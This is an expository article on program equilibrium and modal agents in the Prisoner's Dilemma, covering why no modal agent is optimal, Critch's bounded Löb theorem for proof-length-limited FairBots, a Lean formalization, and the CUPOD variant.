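Deciding whether GL proves an arbitrary formula is PSPACE-complete, meaning it is among the hardest problems solvable with a moderate amount of memory, and all known methods can take exponential time. The difficulty comes from formulas with letters, which may require considering branching trees of worlds. Substituting the two agents' rules into each other removes all letters from a match, so a single chain of worlds is enough, and the number of worlds to calculate grows only with the number of boxes.

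The ModalAgents part of A. M. Berns's Lean library *Formalized Agent Foundations* (2026) formalizes the modal agents of the 2014 paper. Duclaux and colleagues describe it as the closest earlier work to their own. Like the 2014 paper, it uses unlimited provability, so it has no measure of proof length. It also has no evaluator, which would define step by step how a program runs on its opponent's code. Lean checks each step in the proof of a general theorem about modal agents, whereas the earlier software calculates one match at a time, and its result can be wrong if the code contains an error.

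## TrollBot, JustBot and WaitFairBot: why no modal agent is best

PrudentBot gets as much as FairBot against DefectBot, FairBot and a copy of itself, and more against CooperateBot. But no program is best, in the sense of getting at least as much against every opponent as any other program would. For any program X, there is an opponent that defects if its input is the exact text of X and cooperates otherwise. X gets at most 0 against this opponent, while any other program that defects gets 3. A programmer can reward or punish any feature of a program in this way, even the spelling of a variable name.

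The economist Anderlini (1990) had already obtained related impossibility results for players that are computer programs, in *Some notes on Church's thesis and the theory of games*. A simple argument illustrates this kind of result. Suppose a program always halts and finds the best reply to any opponent whose code it reads. In a game that the program wins if the two actions match, an opponent can run the program on the opponent's own code and do the opposite, so the program's reply is never the best one.

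Canning (1992), in *Rationality, Computability, and Nash Equilibrium*, studied games in which both players know each other's algorithms. He showed that rational play is possible, and leads to a Nash equilibrium, if the games are limited to certain solvable ones and the opponents to those that use rational algorithms. Rational play is also possible on many other domains of games and opponents, but each domain needs its own algorithm, and no single algorithm is rational on all of them.

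In the Prisoner's Dilemma, defecting is always the best reply to a fixed program, so the hard part is choosing the program. Canning's remedy of restricting the opponents still makes sense. Modal agents are a natural restriction because they respond to an opponent's behaviour and cannot single it out by its text. But Barasz and colleagues describe three remaining obstacles.

### TrollBot

TrollBot cooperates with an opponent if PA proves that the opponent cooperates with DefectBot, and defects otherwise. Its formula is □q, where q means that the opponent cooperates with DefectBot. The chain of worlds gives its match with FairBot:

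| Action | World 0 | World 1 | World 2 | World 3 and up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FairBot against DefectBot | C | D | D | D |
| TrollBot against FairBot | C | C | D | D |
| FairBot against TrollBot | C | C | C | D |

TrollBot cooperates with FairBot at a world if FairBot cooperates with DefectBot at all lower worlds. FairBot cooperates with TrollBot at a world if TrollBot cooperates with FairBot at all lower worlds. Each row therefore stays C for one more world than the row above. In the actual game, both programs defect and get 0.

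CooperateBot gets 2 against TrollBot, but an odder modal agent gets 3. This agent cooperates if and only if PA proves that its opponent defects against CooperateBot. DefectBot provably does, so the agent cooperates with DefectBot, and TrollBot therefore cooperates with the agent. TrollBot cooperates with CooperateBot, so the agent defects against TrollBot.

A program gets more than 0 against TrollBot only if TrollBot cooperates, which requires PA to prove that the program cooperates with DefectBot. If PA is sound, that program gets −1 against DefectBot when it could have got 0, so no program can do best against both. TrollBot also rules out a more modest goal considered in the forum article *Modal combat*, an unexploitable agent that cooperates with every agent that cooperates with anyone at all.

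Barasz and colleagues state a general theorem that if two modal agents X and Y act differently against some modal agent, then a third modal agent cooperates with X and defects against Y. Suppose that X cooperates with a modal agent W and Y defects against W. PA+n proves the outcome of any given match between modal agents if n is large enough, so we can choose an n for which PA+n proves that X cooperates with W. Let Z cooperate exactly when PA+n proves that its opponent cooperates with W. Then Z cooperates with X. It defects against Y because PA+n is sound and so does not prove the false statement that Y cooperates with W.

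Another version of Z searches for a proof that the opponent defects against W. If n is large enough, this version cooperates with Y and defects against X. So X gets at least 2 and Y at most 0 against one version of Z, and these payoffs are reversed against the other. Therefore neither X nor Y does at least as well as the other against every opponent.

The theorem applies to FairBot and PrudentBot because they act differently against CooperateBot. *Modal combat* describes PrudentBot as dominating FairBot, and this holds against the usual simple opponents. But against a program that cooperates if PA proves that its opponent cooperates with CooperateBot, FairBot scores 2 and PrudentBot scores 0.

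### JustBot

JustBot cooperates with whoever provably cooperates with FairBot:

```
JustBot(X):
    if PA proves [X(FairBot) = C]:
        return C
    otherwise:
        return D
```

FairBot refers to its own code by quining, while JustBot contains a copy of FairBot's code. Both programs search for a proof of the same sentence, so they are behaviourally equivalent, and every modal agent acts the same way against both.

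Therefore, no modal agent can exploit JustBot. If JustBot cooperates with a modal agent X, PA proves that X cooperates with FairBot. If PA is sound, X does cooperate with FairBot, and so also with JustBot.

A much simpler program can exploit JustBot. Let P cooperate if its input is the exact text of FairBot, and defect otherwise. PA proves that P cooperates with FairBot, so JustBot cooperates with P. P defects against JustBot because JustBot's text is different. JustBot therefore gets −1, while FairBot gets 2 against P.

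A ranking that considers only modal opponents must rank FairBot and JustBot equally, even though FairBot is unexploitable and JustBot is not. The same construction works for PrudentBot. A variant that makes PrudentBot's two checks, but asks whether the opponent cooperates with *PrudentBot* rather than with the variant itself, gets the same results as PrudentBot against every modal agent. A program that cooperates only with PrudentBot's exact text exploits this variant. So even if one modal agent were best among modal agents, that would not show it was safe against other programs.

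### WaitFairBot

TrollBot rewards cooperation with DefectBot. WaitFairBot causes a different problem, because its cooperation is hard to prove. There is one version for each number K. Writing □ᴷ⊥ for ⊥ with K boxes in front of it, and p for the opponent's cooperation with WaitFairBot_K, its formula is

¬□ᴷ⁺¹⊥ ∧ □(¬□ᴷ⊥ → p).

The first part means that PA+K is consistent, and the second that PA+K proves that the opponent cooperates. WaitFairBot_K is therefore a FairBot over PA+K with an added consistency condition. The condition is true, but by Gödel's theorem PA+K cannot prove it, so an opponent that needs a proof that WaitFairBot_K cooperates has to search for it in a stronger theory.

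In the chain of worlds, □ᴷ⁺¹⊥ holds at worlds 0 to K, so WaitFairBot_K defects against everyone at those worlds. At a later world it cooperates if the opponent has cooperated at every lower world from K on. This explains why a modal agent X that defects against DefectBot fails to cooperate with WaitFairBot_K once K is large enough:

1. X's action at world K depends only on what its opponent does at lower worlds, against X and against the agents in X's rule.
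2. At those worlds WaitFairBot_K defects against all of them, as DefectBot would. So at world K, X acts against WaitFairBot_K as it acts against DefectBot.
3. X defects against DefectBot, so its row there is D from some world n on. If K is at least n, X defects against WaitFairBot_K at world K.
4. Because of that D, the second part of WaitFairBot_K's formula fails at every world above K. WaitFairBot_K therefore defects at all worlds.

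X gets at most 0 and can get −1. For example, one agent cooperates unless PA proves that the opponent defects against CooperateBot. This agent defects against DefectBot. But WaitFairBot_K cooperates with CooperateBot, so the agent cooperates with WaitFairBot_K and loses to it.

A stronger theory helps against any particular K. Here are the matches of WaitFairBot₂ with three FairBots, with the actions at worlds 0 to 5 in order:

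| Opponent | Opponent's actions | WaitFairBot₂'s actions |
|---|---|---|
| FairBot over PA | C D D D D D | D D D D D D |
| FairBot over PA+2 | C C C D D D | D D D C D D |
| FairBot over PA+3 | C C C C C C | D D D C C C |

A FairBot over PA+m cooperates with WaitFairBot_K exactly when K is less than m, so no m is large enough for every K. Increasing m can also lose cooperation with other agents, since the original PrudentBot cooperates with the FairBot over PA but not with the one over PA+1.

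### Are such opponents contrived?

Barasz and colleagues thought that PrudentBot might still be "good enough" against the modal agents one should expect to meet. Some of these, like CooperateBot and DefectBot, ignore what others will do, and others, like FairBot and PrudentBot, respond sensibly to predictions. They argued that one should not expect a TrollBot or JustBot to arise naturally, though they did not know how to formalize this reasoning.

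This is convincing for TrollBot. A player who submits TrollBot gets 0 against FairBot, PrudentBot and a copy of TrollBot, so there is little reason to submit it. JustBot is harmless as an opponent, since it acts exactly as FairBot does.

But a sensible program can cause PrudentBot the same kind of trouble. *Protective FairBot* is a FairBot with an added condition: it cooperates only if PA proves that the opponent cooperates both with it and with CooperateBot. It is unexploitable. It cooperates with its copy, FairBot and CooperateBot, and it defects against DefectBot. It also defects against PrudentBot, because PrudentBot exploits CooperateBot. A programmer who thinks it is wrong to exploit unconditional cooperators could easily write it. Oesterheld considers it plausible to face programs that apply the same test by simulating how their opponent treats CooperateBot.

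WaitFairBot's delay looks pointless, and two copies of WaitFairBot_K defect against each other. Milder versions of the problem also occur with less strange programs. PrudentBot(0, 1) and PrudentBot(1, 2) defect against each other only because their programmers chose different theories.

The following payoffs are for four programs against six opponents:

| Opponent | CooperateBot | FairBot | PrudentBot | FairBot over PA+1 |
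|---|---|---|---|---|
| CooperateBot | 2 | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| DefectBot | −1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| PrudentBot | −1 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| TrollBot | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| WaitFairBot₀ | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Protective FairBot | 2 | 2 | 0 | 2 |

Even without TrollBot and WaitFairBot₀, the choice between FairBot and PrudentBot depends on how common CooperateBots are relative to protective FairBots. PrudentBot scores 1 point more than FairBot against each CooperateBot and 2 points less against each protective FairBot.

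No program would be best even if we ignored exploitable opponents. TrollBot is exploitable, but adding FairBot's check makes it unexploitable. The modified program still cooperates only with programs that provably cooperate with DefectBot, so CooperateBot gets 2 against it and every program that defects against DefectBot gets 0.

### Programs that reason about all programs

Barasz and colleagues suggested that a mild extension of modal agents, adding quantifiers, might remove some of the obstacles. A modal agent can refer only to a fixed list of other agents, whereas a program with quantifiers could test a statement about all programs. Their example, here called U, cooperates with Y if some theory T proves that Y cooperates with U and that Y is unexploitable, given the consistency of some other theory. U doesn't need to check how Y plays against DefectBot, because CooperateBot is exploitable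 and so fails the test.

U can distinguish JustBot from FairBot because whether a program is unexploitable depends on how others act on reading its text. The program P shows that JustBot is exploitable, so U defects against JustBot. If T is strong enough to prove that FairBot is unexploitable, U cooperates with FairBot by the Löbian circle, and JustBot, which copies FairBot's action, gets −1. TrollBot remains an obstacle, because U defects against DefectBot and so gets 0 against TrollBot.

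How strong T must be depends on the opponents. Against ordinary programs that halt, FairBot is unexploitable as long as PA is consistent, which PA+1 can prove. Idealised programs require a much stronger T. For every arithmetical sentence φ, some idealised program cooperates exactly when φ is true, and FairBot cooperates with it exactly when PA proves φ. Proving FairBot unexploitable then means proving □φ → φ for every φ, and no PA+n can do this. For example, when φ is □ⁿ⊥, PA+n has ¬φ as an axiom, so from □φ → φ it would derive ¬□φ, which expresses the consistency of PA+n itself.

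The method of filling in rows of Cs and Ds does not work for U, because GL has no quantifiers. Barasz and colleagues left open the problem of finding a tractable way to study such programs.

### Later attempts at a criterion

They also left open whether any natural definition of optimality for modal agents is neither trivial nor impossible to satisfy. The clearest positive result since then is about a single agent facing a decision problem in which a formula of GL determines the outcome from the agent's action. The agent, called modal UDT after updateless decision theory, goes through the outcomes from best to worst and takes the first action that provably leads to the outcome under consideration.

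If the outcome provably depends only on which action the agent takes, modal UDT gets the best outcome that any agent could get, provided it searches for proofs in a theory with the right true axioms. According to *Improving the modal UDT optimality result*, the consistency axiom of PA+n is enough if n is large enough for the problem.

No single n is enough for all problems, because for any fixed version of modal UDT, one can construct a problem that computes that version's action and gives the best outcome only to agents that act differently. This resembles Canning's finding that each domain needs its own algorithm. One reader objected that the agents that do better on this problem have only been allowed to think for longer and are no wiser. One could defend PrudentBot's failure against WaitFairBot_K in the same way.

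The positive result does not extend to matches between programs, where the outcome can depend on what PA proves about the agent. For example, no modal agent can get cooperation from both FairBot and a contrary program that cooperates if PA proves that its opponent defects. The agent would have to cooperate with FairBot at every world and defect against the contrary program at every world. All boxes hold at world 0, however, so a modal agent takes the same action there against every opponent. FairBot gets 2 against a copy of itself and DefectBot gets 3 against the contrary program, so no single modal agent can match both scores.

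Using a stronger theory for each successive search does not solve the problem. *PA 100 cannot always predict modal UDT* describes environments that predict the agent's action, where this version of modal UDT does worse than an agent that always takes the same action.

*Modal combat for games other than the prisoner's dilemma* evaluates combinations of agents instead of single agents, using the strong Nash equilibrium, in which no group of players can do better by switching strategies together. The ordinary Prisoner's Dilemma has none, because both players would gain by moving from mutual defection to mutual cooperation. When the players submit modal agents, a pair of FairBots is a strong Nash equilibrium. Neither player can get more than 2 by switching alone, and no outcome is better for one player without being worse for the other. A pair of PrudentBots is also a strong Nash equilibrium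 for the same reasons, so this criterion does not distinguish between the two pairs.

A commenter on *Modal combat* concluded that the evidence points away from any "deeply useful form of optimality" for modal agents. Two works from 2026 take up other questions. Levine poses an open problem about the length of proofs in Löbian cooperation. Duclaux and colleagues look for equilibria within a fixed, finite set of programs, so how well a program does depends on which others are in the set.

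## FairBot with a limit on proof length

FairBot's search can run forever, so nobody could submit it to a real source-code game. FairBotₖ always stops. The number k is its proof budget, the length in symbols of the longest proof it will consider:

```
FairBotₖ(X):
    for each string of at most k symbols, shortest first:
        if the string is a proof of [X(FairBotₖ) = C]:
            return C
    return D
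```

Let S be the theory in which the program searches, either PA or an extension of it. Let □ₖφ be the sentence that φ has a proof in S of at most k symbols. A computer can settle □ₖφ by checking every string of at most k symbols, whereas □φ sets no limit on the length of the proof. Critch, Dennis and Russell call this version of FairBot DUPOC, for "defect unless proof of cooperation", and Duclaux and colleagues call it DupocBot.

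### Why mutual defection looks likely

A proof that FairBotₖ cooperates with its copy has to establish that the copy's search succeeds. The shortest such proof cannot do this by tracing the search. If it has ℓ symbols, the search checks roughly 2^ℓ strings or more before reaching it, so a record of the search would be much longer than the proof.

Another way would be to quote the proof that the copy finds. Each program's proof would then have to contain the other's and so be longer than it, which is impossible. As Duclaux and colleagues note, one might therefore expect an infinite regress, in which the program proves that the program proves that the program proves, and so on. No proof of k symbols could contain all of that, so both copies would fail to find a proof and defect.

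For small k, two copies of FairBotₖ defect against each other. A formal proof contains the sentence it proves, so it is at least as long as that sentence. If k is less than the length of [FairBotₖ(FairBotₖ) = C], neither copy can find a proof.

For large k, however, a third way is to prove that a short proof exists without writing it out. Critch (2016) used this method in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* to prove that two copies of FairBotₖ cooperate whenever k is large enough. A version of the paper appeared in the *Journal of Symbolic Logic* in 2019.

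### Löb's theorem with a parameter

Löb's theorem does not hold when □ is replaced by □ₖ for a fixed number k, because a consistent S can prove □ₖφ → φ without proving φ. For example, let φ be the contradiction ⊥. Since S is consistent, no string of at most k symbols is a proof of ⊥, and S can prove this by checking all of them. S therefore proves □ₖ⊥ → ⊥ but does not prove ⊥.

S proves □ₖφ → φ for every fixed k and every φ. Either φ has a proof of at most k symbols, in which case S proves φ, or it has no such proof, in which case S can confirm this by a finite check. For a fixed k, the implication therefore gives no information about φ.

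Critch replaced φ with a family of sentences φ[k], one for each number k, and required a single proof that covers all of them:

Suppose that for some k₁, S proves "for all k > k₁, □ₖφ[k] → φ[k]". Then there is a k₂ such that, for every k > k₂, φ[k] has a proof in S of at most k symbols.

Checking strings cannot establish this hypothesis, because each check covers only one value of k. If every φ[k] is ⊥, the hypothesis requires S to prove that it has no proof of a contradiction, of any length, which Gödel's second incompleteness theorem rules out.

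Let φ[k] be [FairBotₖ(FairBotₖ) = C]. If this sentence has a proof of at most k symbols, the search finds one and the program returns C. This argument is the same for every k, so S can prove it once, with k as a variable, and the hypothesis holds with k₁ = 0. Therefore, for every k above k₂, φ[k] has a proof of at most k symbols, and both copies find one and cooperate.

### The proof, with lengths

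The proof follows the proof of Löb's theorem, but attaches a limit on proof length to every box. The largest of its three limits is k, the middle one, m, is a third of k rounded down, and the smallest, j, is the cube of the number of binary digits in k. For example, if k is a million, it has 20 binary digits, so m is 333,333 and j is 8,000.

The diagonal lemma also works for formulas with a variable. It gives a formula ψ[k] that means "if ψ[k] has a proof of at most j symbols, then φ[k]". Each line below is a single statement about all sufficiently large k.

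| Line | S proves, for all large k | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | ψ[k] ↔ (□ⱼψ[k] → φ[k]) | diagonal lemma |
| 2 | □ⱼψ[k] → □ₘ(□ⱼψ[k] → φ[k]) | line 1 turns a proof of ψ[k] into a slightly longer proof of the right-hand side |
| 3 | □ⱼψ[k] → □ₘ□ⱼψ[k] | S can check a proof of at most j symbols in at most m symbols |
| 4 | □ⱼψ[k] → □ₖφ[k] | joining the two proofs from lines 2 and 3 |
| 5 | □ₖφ[k] → φ[k] | the theorem's assumption |
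| 6 | □ⱼψ[k] → φ[k] | lines 4 and 5 |
| 7 | ψ[k] | line 6, right-to-left half of line 1 |
| 8 | □ⱼψ[k] | line 7 has a short proof for each k |
| 9 | φ[k] | lines 6 and 8 |

Line 8 depends on how the length of a proof grows with k. The proof of line 7 establishes ψ[k] for all large k, so it has some fixed length N. A proof for one particular k, such as a million, adds a few lines that substitute that number for the variable. The length of these lines depends on the number of digits in k. The total length is therefore N plus a small amount, and this total is below j once k is large enough.

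The same step finishes the argument, because line 9 also has a single proof of fixed length. Each φ[k] therefore has a proof only slightly longer than that, which fits within k symbols for large k. The argument avoids the regress because no line contains the proof that either program will find. The lines refer to that proof only through a box, and the sentence □ₖφ[k] is short however long the proof is.

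For this to work, S must write numbers compactly. If S could write k only as 1 + 1 + … + 1, the sentence φ[k] would have more than k symbols, and no proof of it could fit within the length limit. A binary numeral for k, built by repeatedly doubling and adding 0 or 1, has a length proportional to the number of binary digits in k.

Line 3 is the most demanding. Let E(ℓ) be the number of symbols S needs to prove that a sentence is provable, given a proof of it with ℓ symbols. Line 3 requires E(j) to be at most m. If E(ℓ) is a polynomial in ℓ, this holds for large k, because any fixed power of the number of digits of k is eventually much smaller than k. It fails if E grows like 2^ℓ, because j is at least the number of binary digits in k, so 2^j is at least k.

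The threshold k₂ in the proof above is an ordinary number, although possibly a very large one. This needs checking because PA's axioms also hold in structures that contain, besides 0, 1, 2 and so on, extra elements larger than all of these, called nonstandard numbers. If S proved only that some threshold exists, the only sufficiently large k might be nonstandard, and then no FairBotₖ that anyone could write would cooperate with its copy. But each threshold in the proof is the point from which k exceeds a definite polynomial in its number of digits, or a fixed proof length. Some ordinary number is such a point, and S can prove that it is.

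### What the proof system has to provide

Duclaux and colleagues list four assumptions from which Critch derived the theorem:

- S can express every computable function, so it can describe programs, budgets and the checking of proofs.
- S can write the number k in a number of symbols proportional to its number of digits.
- S can introduce abbreviations, so that a long expression needs writing out only once.
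- S can check a proof of ℓ symbols with a proof whose length is at most a fixed multiple of ℓ.

Any theory that extends PA satisfies the first assumption, and a suitable choice of numerals satisfies the second. The fourth is a substantial claim, because to prove that a given string is a proof, S has to treat the string as a very large number, extract its parts by arithmetic, and prove that each line is an axiom or follows from earlier lines. Each arithmetical step takes several lines to prove, and without abbreviations those lines may repeat long expressions.

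As with the unlimited FairBots, none of these assumptions requires S to be sound, or even consistent.

### Different code and different budgets

Two programmers are unlikely to choose the same code and the same k. If their programs differ but share the same k, the Löbian argument still works. One applies the bounded theorem to the sentence that both programs cooperate, leaving enough room within the limit to derive from it that each program cooperates.

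FairBots with unequal budgets can fail to cooperate. Suppose one has a budget of 10,000 symbols, and the other's budget is an arbitrary number with 20,000 digits. The second program's code contains that number, so any sentence that describes the program by its code is too long to appear in a proof the first program can consider. The first program therefore defects, and an unexploitable opponent then defects too. Raising the first budget doesn't solve the problem, since for any fixed budget there are opponents with longer code.

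Critch's preprint therefore lets the budget grow with the length of the opponent's code. Let |X| be the length of X's code, and let G be an increasing function. A family of programs Aₖ, one for each k, is *G-fair* if, for every opponent X, S proves that

if [X(Aₖ) = C] has a proof of at most k + G(|X|) symbols, then Aₖ cooperates with X.

If Aₖ and Bₖ are both G-fair and G grows quickly enough, there is a number r such that Aₘ and Bₙ cooperate for all m and n above r. The budgets m and n can be as far apart as one likes. The bounded theorem gives this result when applied to the sentence φ[k], "Aₘ and Bₙ cooperate with each other for all m and n above 2k":

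1. Suppose φ[k] has a proof of at most k symbols, and choose any m and n above 2k.
2. Putting m and n in place of the variables gives a proof that Bₙ cooperates with Aₘ. Its length is at most k plus a fixed multiple of the number of digits in m and n.
3. The budget of Aₘ is m + G(|Bₙ|). Half of m covers the k symbols, and the other half covers the digits of m if m is large. Since the code of Bₙ contains the number n, G(|Bₙ|) covers the digits of n, provided G grows faster than any fixed multiple of its argument, as G(ℓ) = ℓ² does.
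4. Aₘ therefore cooperates with Bₙ. The same argument with the names exchanged shows that Bₙ cooperates with Aₘ, so φ[k] is true.
5. S can carry out steps 1 to 4 for all large k, so by the bounded theorem φ[k] has a proof for all large k.

Each of the two families only needs to cooperate whenever a proof of the required length exists, and S must be able to prove that each family does this. The families don't need a common ancestor, programming language or search order.

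A G-fair program can still be exploited. CooperateBot, for example, is G-fair for every G because it cooperates whether or not there is a proof. FairBotₖ, like FairBot, is unexploitable if S is sound. If every opponent halts, it is enough for S to be consistent.

This holds for every k. If S proves only true statements about the opponent, it has no proof of any length that a defecting opponent will cooperate. Proof length matters only for cooperation, which requires a proof short enough to fit within k.

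FairBotₖ defects against a cooperative opponent if the shortest proof of its cooperation has more than k symbols. It therefore defects against CooperateBot when k is small, and Duclaux and colleagues prove mutual cooperation between the two only for sufficiently large k. Defecting against CooperateBot earns FairBotₖ 3 points instead of 2, but FairBotₖ loses 2 points against its own copy if k is too small.

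The other drawback is computing time. FairBotₖ stops early if it finds a proof, but before it defects it must check every string of up to k symbols. With only two symbols in the alphabet and k = 1,000, that is about 10³⁰¹ strings. A cleverer search might find an existing proof sooner, but it would still need a rule for stopping when there is none.

### The proof in Lean

Duclaux and colleagues proved the bounded theorem and its consequences for FairBotₖ in Lean 4. They defined a suitable S and established the properties they needed, rather than assuming that such an S exists. Their S is PA with two extra symbols for the actions C and D, and an axiom that one of the symbols equals 0 and the other equals 1. They left unspecified which symbol equals 0 because this helps in a later argument about CUPOD, a mirror image of FairBotₖ.

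A proof in their system is a tree whose nodes each carry a set of formulas and follow from the nodes above by a rule. The length of a proof is the total number of symbols at all its nodes, so a formula that appears at ten nodes counts ten times. This is a stricter measure than Critch's, and the Lean proof does not use abbreviations.

A polynomial bound replaces the linear bound on the length of checking proofs. If a sentence has a proof of ℓ symbols, S can prove that it does with a proof whose length is a polynomial in ℓ of degree 16. S must also be able to prove this result, because S proves line 3. A polynomial bound is enough because the argument only checks proofs of length j, which is much smaller than k.

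This one result accounts for 96,000 of the roughly 159,000 lines in the project:

| Part of the project | Lines of Lean |
|---|---|
| The theory S, proof length, the programs, and the bounded Löb theorem assuming the checking bound | 23,000 |
| Proof of the checking bound | 96,000 |
| Matches between twelve programs | 20,000 |
| Programs with partial information about their opponents | 14,000 |
| Reading guide and audit | 6,000 |

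The human researchers designed the definitions, theorem statements and overall structure. Agents built on Anthropic's Claude Opus and Claude Fable models wrote most of the code. The work took about two months and produced around 11,000 theorems and lemmas.

Readers don't have to trust the models that wrote the proofs, because Lean's kernel, the small program at its core, checks every step. The project adds no axioms to Lean's three standard ones and never uses `sorry`, the keyword that lets Lean accept an unfinished proof.

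A reader still has to trust the kernel, the Foundation library (which defines first-order arithmetic and formal proof), and ten definitions written for the project. These ten specify, among other things, the axioms of S, the length of a proof, the meaning of □ₖ, how programs are encoded as numbers, and what a program does against a given opponent. The kernel cannot detect a definition that differs from what a reader takes it to mean. For example, if the definition of proof length left out some symbols, every theorem would still pass the check but would be about a different measure of length. A reader therefore has to check the ten definitions by eye, but not the 159,000 lines.

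In Lean, a mathematical relation defines what each program does. For a program that searches for a proof, the relation depends on whether a proof of at most k symbols exists. The search would end in principle, but no computer could complete it, so the researchers prove what each program does instead of running it.

The twelve programs form 78 pairings, counting each program against a copy of itself, and the project has determined the outcomes of 69. The other nine depend on how long a proof must be to show that a search has failed. That length doesn't matter when FairBotₖ plays a copy of itself, because the search succeeds.

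### A gap in the published theorem

Before these Lean results, an AI model had found a gap in the published proof of Critch's theorem. Levine reports that he asked OpenAI's GPT 5.6 Sol to audit open problems that another model had written for his repository, Math for AI Safety (MAIS). While checking a problem about the length of Löbian proofs, Sol found the gap and proposed a repair. Critch corrected the theorem's hypothesis in a post on X on 28 July 2026. Levine adds that a version of the theorem has been proved in Lean. By this he means an earlier workshop paper by Duclaux and others, which used a specially designed proof system.

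Levine does not describe the gap, but his name for the condition that the theorem requires, "internal domination", fits the step from lines 2 and 3 to line 4. Critch's theorem is more general than the version above, because the budget in the hypothesis can be f(k) instead of k, for a function f that grows fast enough. The proof has to compare f(k) with the lengths of the proofs it combines. Since line 4 is something S proves, S must also prove that f(k) eventually exceeds, or dominates, these lengths, and it isn't enough for this to be true.

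An example shows that the difference matters. Define f(k) to be 0 if S has a proof of a contradiction with at most k symbols, and k otherwise. If S is consistent, f(k) is always k. Let φ[k] be the sentence that S has no proof of a contradiction with at most k symbols. For every k there are two cases:

- If φ[k] is true, the implication "if φ[k] has a proof of at most f(k) symbols, then φ[k]" is true as well.
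- If φ[k] is false, f(k) is 0. No proof has 0 symbols, so the implication is again true.

S can carry out this reasoning for all k at once, so the hypothesis holds. By line 9, S would then prove φ[k] for all large k. This amounts to S proving its own consistency, which contradicts Gödel's theorem. The proof fails because S can't disprove that f(k) is 0 from some point on.

With the plain budget k, S can prove the comparison, since it can prove that k eventually exceeds any particular polynomial in the number of digits of k. Duclaux and colleagues state the theorem for this case, and their Lean proof includes every comparison. The result that two copies of FairBotₖ cooperate therefore does not depend on the faulty hypothesis. For a G-fair program with an unusual function G, S must also be able to prove that G grows fast enough.

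### How large must k be?

No one has calculated the proof-length limit at and above which two copies of FairBotₖ cooperate. The Lean proof does not give a number either, because some steps use Gödel's completeness theorem, which states that a sentence has a proof if it holds in every structure satisfying the axioms. The theorem does not indicate how long that proof is. For example, Duclaux and colleagues use it to show that S proves the hypothesis of the bounded theorem for FairBotₖ, and the length of that proof affects the threshold.

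In principle, a computer could find a sufficient budget by searching through all proofs in S. For some particular number K, S proves "for all k > K, FairBotₖ cooperates with its copy", so the search would eventually reach a proof of a sentence of this form. But it would take impractically long, for the same reason that FairBotₖ's own search does.

The degree of 16 gives some idea of how large k must be for the known argument to work. Line 3 needs the work of checking a proof of length j to stay below a third of k. Suppose, generously, that this work is exactly j¹⁶, that j is only the number of binary digits in k, and that checking can use all of k instead of a third. If k has n binary digits, the condition is roughly n¹⁶ ≤ 2ⁿ. Apart from n = 1, this holds only when n is at least 109, which means a k of around 10³³. The real constants would raise this estimate, and a better bound on the work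 of checking would lower it. The estimate covers only this proof of cooperation, and two copies may cooperate at much smaller k through a shorter proof that nobody has found.

The smallest budget at which two copies cooperate might also be lower than the budget from which they always cooperate. FairBotₖ and FairBotₖ₊₁ are different programs, so a proof that two copies of one cooperate doesn't automatically give a proof for the other. Two copies could therefore cooperate at some k and defect at k + 1.

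Levine poses the general question as the open problem MAIS-01, which uses the ordinary, unbounded box. Suppose S proves □P → P in at most k symbols. By Löb's theorem, S also proves P. The problem is to find the least function F such that P always has a proof of at most F(k, |P|) symbols, where |P| is the length of P. Here k bounds the length of the proof of □P → P and is not a program's budget.

The longest step in the standard proof of Löb's theorem is again the proof of □ψ, which checks the proof of ψ inside S. If this check takes polynomially many symbols, as Duclaux and colleagues prove for their system, F should be polynomial. Levine asks for such a bound in a standard system with explicit constants, which would turn the argument "from a possibility theorem into a budget".

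For the first case involving a game, Levine proposes fixing one system and one coding, proving internal domination for that choice, and then using "the repaired cooperation argument" to calculate a threshold for FairBotₖ. The phrase appears to refer to the original argument for cooperation, using the theorem with its corrected hypothesis. The Lean project has done all of this for its own S except calculate the threshold.

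Levine also suggests an experiment that doesn't require a general theorem. One would write out two programs in full, run the bounded search in a weak proof system, and record the smallest k at which they cooperate. Repeating this for many pairs of programs would show whether the threshold grows polynomially with the length of their code. The system would have to be weak enough for the shortest proof to be very short, because the number of strings to check grows exponentially with proof length.

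## Programs with other conditions: CUPOD, CIMCIC and DIMCID

FairBotₖ defects by default and cooperates if it finds a proof of at most k symbols that its opponent will cooperate. Critch and colleagues also studied programs with a different default action or a different sentence to prove. These small changes can reverse the outcome of a match, and the result is often not what one would expect from the program's description.

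### CUPOD

CUPOD stands for "cooperate unless proof of defection". It is FairBotₖ with the two actions exchanged:

```
CUPODₖ(X):
    if some string of at most k symbols proves [X(CUPODₖ) = D]:
        return D
    otherwise:
        return C
```

If S, the theory in which the programs search for proofs, is sound, CUPODₖ never exploits its opponent, because it defects only after proving that the opponent defects. But an opponent can exploit CUPODₖ. If CUPODₖ searches only proofs of up to 10 characters, it cooperates with DefectBot, because no proof that DefectBot defects is that short. Critch and colleagues estimate that a billion characters, about 200,000 pages, would be enough for such a proof in any reasonable proof language, and with that limit CUPODₖ defects.

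CUPODₖ seems more generous than FairBotₖ, and many readers expected it to reach mutual cooperation more easily. Two copies of CUPODₖ cooperate when k is too small for any relevant proof, but they defect when k is large. The argument is the same one that shows two copies of FairBotₖ cooperate. A proof of at most k symbols that the copies defect would make them defect, so by the bounded version of Löb's theorem such a proof exists once k is large enough.

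The chain of worlds gives the same result for two copies of CUPOD with no limit on proof length. Each copy cooperates exactly when ¬□¬p holds, where p means that its opponent cooperates with it. At world 0 every statement that begins with □ is true, including □¬p, so both copies defect. At each later world, □¬p holds because both copies defect at all lower worlds, so they defect at that world too.

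Critch and colleagues asked about 100 computer science students and faculty what two copies of FairBotₖ would do against each other. After five minutes of discussion in small groups, about 95% wrongly guessed that the proof search would fail and both copies would defect by default. The same reasoning implies that two copies of CUPODₖ would cooperate, which is also wrong.

### Institutions as programs

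Critch and colleagues propose reading these programs as models of institutions, such as two companies that can inspect each other's bylaws, policies and staff. A FairBot-like institution has a policy of cooperating once it concludes that the other will. They draft a "cooperative affidavit" for two such institutions, a signed document with the inspection records attached. It contains a prediction that both institutions will cooperate and a statement that members of both can read and understand the document. Because both institutions follow this policy, the prediction comes true.

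The affidavit's argument is circular in the same way as the sentence "if this sentence is provable, both cooperate", and it works because each institution has already adopted the right policy. The affidavit is not a contract and adds no means of enforcement.

By contrast, two CUPOD-like institutions cooperate as long as they do not understand each other well, but each is ready to defect once it can confidently predict that the other will. The same affidavit would be valid for them with "defect" in place of "cooperate". Critch and colleagues therefore advise institutions that are about to reveal their inner workings to switch from CUPOD-like to FairBot-like policies first.

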